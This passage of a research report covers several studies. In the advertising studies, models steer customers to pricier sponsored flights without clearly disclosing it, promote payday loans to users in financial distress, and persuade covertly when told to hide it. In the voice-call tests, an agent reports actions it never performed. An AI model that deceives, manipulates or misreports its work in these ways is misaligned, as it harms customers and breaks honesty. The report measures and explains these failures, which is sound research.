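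*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict of interest. Each model acted as a booking assistant with instructions that gently favoured certain airlines, and had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one at about half the price. According to the marketing site Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

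Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% to 81%. In another test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline, but GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one in 79 of 100 trials. In 71% of those, it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The models' recommendations depended on more than how much the site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most seven percentage points. The customer's wealth had a much larger effect. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15% of trials for people with $500 and in about 90% for people with $200,000.

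This apparent sensitivity to what people could afford did not extend to loans. When instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, the open models did so to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or such a loan, even if it was a warning. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflates the count by less than 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out a larger error.

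Customers could largely undo the bias towards sponsored flights. When they asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced it to 2.4%, so the table may add little. An instruction from the deployer to serve only the customer worked less well, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

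*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on real choices. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books for promotion. Detection in the table is the share of the books a participant suspected that were actually promoted, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

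| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels changed people's choices by an amount that could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intent made it harder to detect but also less persuasive. The promoted books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. The book experiment shows how strongly a model can steer buyers, and the flight experiment shows that many models will steer them towards a worse deal.

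### Simulated buyers, small models and disputed labels

Models played the customers in all the training experiments, so the results might depend on how a model imitates a shopper. Two checks with people partly answer this objection. For *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and in every pair most preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. El and Zou's check confirms the gain in sales but not the rise in misrepresentation. None of these studies trained a model on feedback from real customers, who can look up facts and might punish false claims.

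The objection about model size remains largely unanswered. The models whose replies became more misleading had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The advertising experiments did include leading models, but they changed the models' instructions rather than their training.

Developers don't usually rely on raters who know nothing about the subject. OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4 more accurate on TruthfulQA, while training on immediate ratings in *RLHS* lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy at spotting hallucinated answers from 57% to 50%. The results may differ because of how well raters could check the answers. If so, a shop that trains on its customers' ratings runs a greater risk of making its model less accurate than a developer that pays people to verify answers, because customers ask about things they don't know.

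Models also did most of the grading, and the choice of grader can change a result considerably. Maier and colleagues found that three graders put the rate of sponsored recommendations in the same replies at 47%, 65% and 71%. With all three, however, the results showed that the customers' counter-instructions removed most of the bias, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than its absolute rates.

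People also disagree about what counts as misleading. In *Machine Bullshit*, 1,200 participants labelled replies for the four kinds of language. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge matched the majority's label in 70 to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of people agreed. In a second study, participants agreed with the model's labels in 89 to 96% of individual judgements, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably swayed them.

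The counts of paltering and weasel words are therefore uncertain. The rise in false claims about product features is more certain, because the researchers could compare each claim with the product record. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception and found that belief misalignment, which concerns how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, was the closest to human ratings. A shop could measure the subtler cases in a similar way by asking customers after a chat what they now believe about the product or the returns policy, and comparing their answers with its records.

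## Benchmarks of factual accuracy

Most of the experiments so far used small models, which the researchers often altered, but a deployer choosing a product needs to know how often the models on sale make false statements. Benchmarks score many models' answers to the same set of questions. Some test whether a model can answer correctly without looking anything up. Others supply a document and check whether the model's answers keep to it, which is closer to what a shop's AI assistant does when it answers customers from the returns page.

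### Questions answered from memory

TruthfulQA, one of the tests OpenAI used on GPT-4, checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model can avoid these and still not know specific product details, such as a zip's part number. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, comes closer to testing that kind of knowledge because it asks for single facts. It had some wrong reference answers, some repeated questions and a bias towards certain topics, so researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research produced a 1,000-question revision, SimpleQA Verified.

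Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a much harder test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several answers, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case from 2020.

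The model gets no documents or search tool and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct (accurate but not precise enough) or an abstention. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, "25" is partially correct, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention.

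With c correct, i incorrect and p partially correct answers, and a abstentions, the three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. If a model has an accuracy of 62% and a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 38% of questions, or 19% of all questions. Its net score is 62 − 19 = 43.

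A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test. That model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, nearly the same share as Haiku.

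The net score subtracts one point for each error, which matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, though none came close to always abstaining.

### Who leads, and on which measure

Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so a drop in score between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

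Scores on version 1 rose quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives these leaders on the current version:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort | 67 |
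| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort | 79% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, based on the difference between its accuracy and its net score. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was roughly 57%.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, but it wasn't among the top three for net score, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. Whether it is better than Fable 5.2 depends on the cost of an error. For the shop in the earlier example, which loses three times as much from a wrong answer as it saves with a correct one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it answered more than 55% of the questions correctly.

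LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that small can store few facts, so it probably got this rate by declining to answer most questions.

Newer models don't always give both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more correct answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, but also about 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. In contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and that its accuracy was four points higher.

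The overall leader may not be the best choice for a particular business. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Answers checked against a document

A document test supplies the facts, and the grader checks whether they support the answer. In the most detailed method, a model splits the answer into claims, short statements that each make one point, and compares each one with the source. For example, the jacket shop's assistant might have the current returns page and reply, "You can return the jacket within 30 days unless it was a sale item, and we will refund the postage."

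| Claim | The page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns within 30 days | Gives this rule | Supported |
| It does not take back sale items | Gives this exception | Supported |
| It refunds the postage | Does not mention postage | Unsupported |

One claim in three is unsupported, but so is one reply in one, and a benchmark can report either figure. If each claim has a probability q of being unsupported, independently of the others, then

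share of replies with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in a reply. With q at 2% and ten claims, the result is 18%. (These are invented numbers.) Two tests could therefore give the same model hallucination rates of 2% and 18%.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, scores whole summaries. Its leaderboard uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Each model has to summarise every article using only the information in it. Vectara's detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as errors, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. The leaderboard therefore also lists how often each model produced a summary.

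When Vectara introduced this set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several more capable models had higher rates, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. One of the complex articles, a manual on how a device's start-up pins set its boot order, is much harder to summarise than a returns page.

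A summary can also avoid errors by leaving out nearly everything. To guard against this, FACTS Grounding, a test by Google DeepMind (2024), first checks whether the response properly addresses the request, and only then whether the document supports the response. A reply such as "Please see our returns page" would fail the first check, even though it contains nothing false. Three models from different developers judge the responses, and the final score averages their verdicts over 1,719 examples. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact checking benchmark*, the documents include retail material, and the tasks are summarising, rephrasing and answering questions without specialist knowledge.

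Google later combined an updated version of this test with three others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on documents, with 74.2%. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.2%. These figures predate today's leading models. Under the original rules, a response could also fail for being unhelpful, so the remaining quarter of responses did not necessarily contain hallucinations.

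Neither test would catch the 45-day reply in the jacket example, which came from an outdated page. The reply that left out the sale exception could also pass. To catch omissions in a test on images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question. A response must include these facts and contradict nothing. One model covered all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it described the artist's black signature as white. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the requirement on essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% of responses against 60%) but avoided contradictions less often (59% against 65%). Answer length may explain the difference, because a longer answer leaves out less but has more chances to be wrong.

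### Why the rankings differ

Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models two of the FACTS tests, one on documents and one on memory. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Documents | Rank | Memory | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 1 | 63.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 2 | 30.7% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 3 | 55.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 4 | 76.4% | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 5 | 30.6% | 10 |
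| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 7 | 16.0% | 14 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 14 | 57.1% | 4 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. A model's rank on memory is therefore a weak predictor of how it will handle a deployer's help pages.

The main reason is that the tests reward different abilities. Scores on a memory test depend on how many facts a model has stored, and Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally store more. A document test supplies the facts, so a small model is at less of a disadvantage. Wide knowledge can even lower a model's score on a document test, because adding a true fact that isn't in the document counts as an error.

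The scoring also affects the results. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on the memory questions, which gives no credit for abstaining. This may have lowered the scores of Anthropic's models, which had the three lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) at its release.

Even benchmarks that both test faithfulness to a supplied document can rank models differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well on FACTS Grounding, but neither was among the best on Vectara's leaderboard. Vectara tests only short summaries and fails a whole summary if it scores below a cut-off, while FACTS Grounding includes questions and penalises unhelpful responses.

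The document score is more relevant for an assistant that answers from help pages, but stored knowledge still helps it find the right page. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that interprets "MCP" as "Multi Client Persistence" and searches for that, when the user means Model Context Protocol. Similarly, a clothing shop's assistant may search for the wrong thing if it hasn't learned that "GTX" on a label means Gore-Tex.

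### Whether longer reasoning reduces errors

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and deployers can often choose how much. Several of the models with hallucination rates above 10% in Vectara's results were reasoning models, which seems to count against reasoning, but those models also differ from the others in size and training. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, scored 46%. GPT-5 also reasons but scored 70%, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the variation.

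*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. They were better at abstaining when asked directly whether something existed, but worse on the other types of question. However, letting a model reason for longer did not raise its hallucination rate. The open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low, although at medium and high it often exceeded the length limit.

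Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience v1.1 support the same conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum effort, and its net score rose from 64 to 67, so it gave more correct answers without giving more wrong ones. This comparison is more informative than one between different models because only the effort setting changed.

How a developer trains a model to reason may affect hallucination more than how long the model reasons. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that hallucination falls when developers first train a model on example answers and then reward it for correct results. Using only one stage tends to increase hallucination. The survey describes the question as still in dispute.

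*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small models on questions that came with a source text. It found unsupported statements in their answers and, more often, in their reasoning. Even a correct answer could follow from unsupported reasoning. A shop that shows customers the reasoning, or uses it to check the answer, could therefore pass on errors that aren't in the answer itself.

### Errors in the grading

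Models grade most of these tests, and they make mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 claims that an automatic checker had labelled. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If a checker with these accuracy rates flagged 20 claims out of 100 as unsupported, about 13 of those would be unsupported, along with two or three of the 80 it passed. The true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not 20%.

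The automatic judge in the FACTS image test has a similar weakness. Human annotators confirmed 63% of the contradictions it reported, and it detected 78% of the contradictions they found.

Grading is more reliable when there is a short reference answer. In *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked every verdict of an automatic judge on two tests of recalling earlier conversations. Its verdicts matched the experts' majority 97.4% of the time in one test and 92.2% in the other. The judge often marked correct answers wrong only because they were worded differently. Correcting the verdicts left the two best methods in first and second place, so rankings may stay the same even when grading errors distort the scores.

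Document tests have no such short answer, and Vectara's leaderboard relies on a single detection model. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors of this type perform poorly on a set of difficult, human-labelled summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from a team at Vectara, therefore proposes a second leaderboard. Its judge is first shown other models' responses to the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. These examples brought its verdicts notably closer to human ones, but the method works only for articles that people have already annotated. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that leading detectors had ample room for improvement on document-based tests, and that simply asking a language model to judge worked about as well as specialised methods.

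The reference answers can be wrong too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces such mistakes to three sources. The most common is the way the benchmark was built, for instance when a format rule marks the worse of two responses as correct. Other mistakes were copied from older benchmarks, sometimes into many variants. The rest occur in questions that have no single best answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for similar faults in fact-checking benchmarks, using language models to flag suspicious labels for people to review. It published the ambiguous examples as a separate set, because marking a model wrong on them reveals little about its accuracy.

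These faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's reference answers were wrong, they would barely affect the score of a model that fails half the questions. For a model marked wrong on 12% of questions, like Fable 5.2, they could account for up to a quarter of its apparent errors.

### Leaked questions and unusually hard ones

If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat the answers, and its score no longer predicts how well it would answer similar questions. Benchmark developers therefore keep some or all of their questions private. Cheng and colleagues published half of their 2,104 memory questions and left the testing to Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions.

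Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on its public and private questions when it launched version 1.1. On average, net scores were only 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Models that had memorised the public questions would have done better on them, so leaks had probably not affected the results at that point. The check can't detect leaks of the private questions, and it will need repeating as developers train new models on text from the web.

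A harder problem for deployers is that the benchmark questions are unlike the ones their customers ask. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and used leading models' results to make sure the set was difficult enough. Cheng and colleagues chose the least common of the topics that interest many users and kept only questions that were difficult for a group of open models. Selecting hard questions makes it easier to tell good models apart, but it also raises every model's error rate. Most models' scores fell, for example, when the company removed the easy questions for AA-Omniscience v1.1.

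Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of a shop's questions are easy and its assistant gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 5% are as hard as a benchmark's and it gets 12% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then 1.55%. A second model that also got 12% of the hard questions wrong, but 3% of the easy ones, would have an overall error rate of 3.45%, and the two would have the same benchmark score. A shop can use published scores to narrow its choice, but it has to test the remaining models on its own customers' questions and help pages.

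## Simulated customer-service tests

The benchmarks described so far grade single answers, but a customer-service assistant holds a conversation and may change the company's records. It can state the returns policy correctly and still refund the wrong order. To test the whole task, researchers invent a small company with a written policy and a database. One model acts as the service agent and another as the customer. The researchers decide in advance what the database should contain if the agent handles the request correctly.

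### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Many of these tests build on τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. According to *CAST* (2026), its retail part has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Another 50 tasks concern airline bookings.

The agent's input contains the policy and a list of tools. The model playing the customer gets private instructions about who the customer is and what she wants. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to ask the customer.

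τ-bench checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the information she needed. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept both checks for these tasks in the test's first successor. Suppose a customer wants to return a scarf and a jacket and asks how much money she will get back. The scarf cost £20, and the jacket was a sale item, which she can neither return nor exchange. Four agents would score as follows in this invented case.

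| What the agent does | Database | Required information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the scarf's return and tells her she will get £20 | Right | Right | Pass |
| Records both returns and tells her she will get £80 | Wrong | Wrong | Fail |
| Tells her it has recorded the scarf's return for £20, but calls no tool | Wrong | Right | Fail |
| Records the scarf's return, tells her £20, and adds that she can exchange the jacket | Right | Right | Pass |

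The third agent fails because the database contains no return, even though its message sounds right. The fourth agent passes despite making a false statement, because the statement changed no record and didn't concern the refund the customer had asked about. A τ-bench score therefore doesn't measure how often an agent hallucinates. When an agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent can pass the database check even if it invents its reason for refusing.

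### Phone repairs, bank documents and spoken calls

In many support conversations, the customer has to do part of the work. Barres and colleagues added a phone company where the agent can enable roaming, but only the simulated customer can turn off airplane mode on her phone. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. When the models could operate the phone themselves, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer. Newer models complete nearly all of these tasks.

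In the shop, airline and phone tests, the agent has the whole policy in its input. In *τ-Knowledge*, it has to search a bank's 698 documents, and the average task requires about 19 of them and 9.5 tool calls. Some tools are described only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document can't carry out the request. The best combination of model and search method completed 25.5% of the tasks. The best result rose to 39.7% when agents received exactly the documents each task required, so poor search explains only some of the failures. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake, as longer conversations do.

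*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the retail, airline and phone tasks into spoken calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. The three voice systems in the study completed 31 to 51% with clear audio, and 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. On the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for xAI's system and by one for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so results for real speakers may differ.

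The next table compares early and later results. The later ones come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* and Sierra's *τ-voice*.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Bank documents | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Spoken calls in realistic conditions | 30% (gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026) |

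Sierra attributes the latest jump in the voice results to a model that reasons before it speaks. On the bank test, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 score within a point of the leader, and all three fail about half the tasks.

Salesforce's *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on a wider range of office work with customer records. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that needed a single exchange, but only about 35% of those that needed several. They did best on set workflows, where the top agents exceeded 83% in single exchanges. The agents also did little to protect confidential information. Instructing them to protect it helped, but often made them worse at the task itself. Progress on the phone test suggests that current models would do better.

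Other tests have an agent run a business for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. *AutoVend* (2026) gives an agent 20 machines and a shared warehouse, and four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. Both tests measure how competently an agent runs a business, not how honestly it treats customers. If a test counted only profit, an agent could raise its score by withholding refunds it owed. The experiments on training models to win sales are better evidence on that risk.

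### Repeated attempts at the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

With a 90% chance per attempt, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

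pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The benchmark's overall figure is the average across its tasks.

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests a month to exchange a jacket for another size, and its AI agent has a 90% chance of handling each one correctly. About 1,000 customers a month will get the wrong result. If two customers make the same request, there is an 18% chance that one succeeds and the other doesn't (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A manager who tests the exchange once will probably see it work and learn little about how often it fails.

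The 43% figure applies only if every task has the same chance of success. An agent could average 90% by always succeeding at nine kinds of request and always failing at the tenth. Its pass^8 would also be 90%, and the shop could send the tenth kind to its staff.

The bank results lie between these extremes. With one search method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 24.7% of attempts and completed 13 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts, for a pass^4 of 13.4%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been about 0.4%. The model therefore handled a small group of tasks dependably, and a bank could identify them by running each task several times.

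In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 26 airline tasks five times each on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, even when the researchers turned off random sampling on the models that allowed this. Small differences in how servers do the calculations can still change a reply. The researchers measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time at every task.

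On the full set of 50 airline tasks in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the most consistent agent, with a consistency score of 0.72, was also the least accurate, at 21%, because it failed so regularly. Consistency scores therefore need to be read alongside accuracy. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions, the agents kept between 77% and 100% of their original accuracy.

A company needs a more reliable agent when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an aid to a person but unacceptable when it acts alone, as a customer-service chatbot usually does. A chatbot could transfer difficult cases to a person if its confidence predicted its errors well, and on the airline tasks recent models have generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

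### What the agents get wrong

A failed task can involve a broken rule, a wrong action, a false statement or several of these. To look for broken rules, Rabanser and colleagues had a model read each conversation and check for four violations:

- changing records without authorisation
- charging or refunding the wrong amount
- skipping the identity check
- letting a customer talk the agent out of the policy

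Wrong amounts were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but rare violations can still be serious. On Princeton's full airline set, agents committed violations in 5% to 41% of attempts, and the agent with the lowest rate had the most severe violations on average. That average probably rests on only about a dozen cases, so the result could be due to chance.

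*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed conversations and found that each additional deviation in an action that changes records cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 24% (odds of 0.32 to 1). A deployer could therefore concentrate its checks on the tools that change records.

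*τ-Knowledge* used models to explain the failures on the bank tasks and then grouped the explanations. The four patterns it highlights account for a little under half of the failures.

| Pattern | Approximate share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient search and unjustified assumptions | 23% | A customer asks for the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
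| Missed connections between products | 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate, although another account pays more without it |
| Wrong order of actions | 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so the bank rejects it |
| Trusting the customer's account | 4% | A customer claims that the bank has approved her disputes, and the agent credits her without checking |

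The first two patterns can mislead a customer about the bank's products, even if the agent quotes each document accurately. The last pattern resembles models' tendency to accept false premises, but here the agent could have checked the claim against the bank's records.

Ray and colleagues found that the agent sometimes reported actions it hadn't completed. In one call, it told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Two people labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. They traced 29 failures to the agent's reasoning, 26 to mishearing, 12 to hallucination, and 10 to the agent going silent or running out of time. The simulated customer caused the other 14. Mishearing often blocked a call at the start because the agent got the customer's name or email address wrong even after the customer had spelled it out.

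The researchers had chosen tasks that models could complete in writing or with clear audio, so these shares don't describe voice failures in general. But they show that a model can give a false report even on a task it is able to complete. A customer who is falsely told that her delivery address has been changed has no reason to call back until her parcel goes to the old one.

### Simulated customers, consistent documents and wrong answer keys

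The model playing the customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the shop conversations, 47% of the airline conversations and 16% of the phone company conversations. The phone company's customers were more reliable because their simulated phones limited what they could do. Most errors were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations they made the task impossible to complete, so even a perfect agent would score only about 87% there. In *τ-Knowledge*, which used a newer model as the customer, only 4 of 194 conversations contained an error this serious.

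In other ways, simulated customers are too easy to serve. Those in *τ-Knowledge* don't reproduce the slang, faulty grammar and differences in expertise of real customers. Those in *τ-Voice* are more patient than real callers and have perfect memories. A simulated customer's personality can also affect the results. On the phone tasks, agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who was easily flustered by technology. τ-trait, a variant that *CAST* describes, adds more varied customers and telehealth tasks. Simulator errors lower an agent's score and easy customers probably raise it, so a company can't tell from the score alone whether its own agent would do better or worse with real customers.

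The documents are also tidier than a real company's. The policies in the original shop and airline tests are short enough to fit in the agent's instructions. The bank test's collection is much longer, but its developers generated it from a single consistent set of facts and reviewed it for errors. An agent in that test is unlikely to find an old page that contradicts the current one, as happened with the 45-day reply in the jacket example. It could do well on the bank test and still mislead customers of a company that doesn't maintain its help pages.

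Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* also mentions requests that were impossible because they referred to past dates. If all 24 tasks had penalised correct behaviour, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. The most accurate agent on Princeton's full set scored 58.8%, so a large share of its apparent failures may have come from faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that all agents were more accurate on the 26 sound tasks. Their calibration generally improved too, because the faulty tasks had made some correct, confident agents look overconfident.

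In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected tasks in the shop, airline and phone tests, drawing on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks. Scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable. The model that simulates the customer also varies. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, *τ-Knowledge* used GPT-5.2 and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. A gap of a few points between two published scores may therefore come from the simulated customer or the task corrections rather than the agent.

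## Audits and measurements of assistants in use

Simulated customers ask only what researchers have told them to ask, so developers also examine real conversations, and outsiders question live products, to see how assistants perform in actual use. Developers have far more data than outsiders but publish only a few totals. Broadcasters, consumer groups and journalists publish more detail, but they can test only assistants that are open to the public.

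### Factual errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT. A grading model with web access extracts the factual claims from each response and looks for minor and major errors. OpenAI then calculates two rates:

claim error rate = claims with a minor or major error ÷ all factual claims

response error rate = responses with at least one major error ÷ all responses

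The models could search the web during the test. The results come from a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

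gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims as o3 (last column), so it didn't improve merely by saying less. It made about 7.5 claims per response, about 0.34 of them wrong, while o3 averaged more than one wrong claim per response. If gpt-5-thinking's errors were spread at random, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

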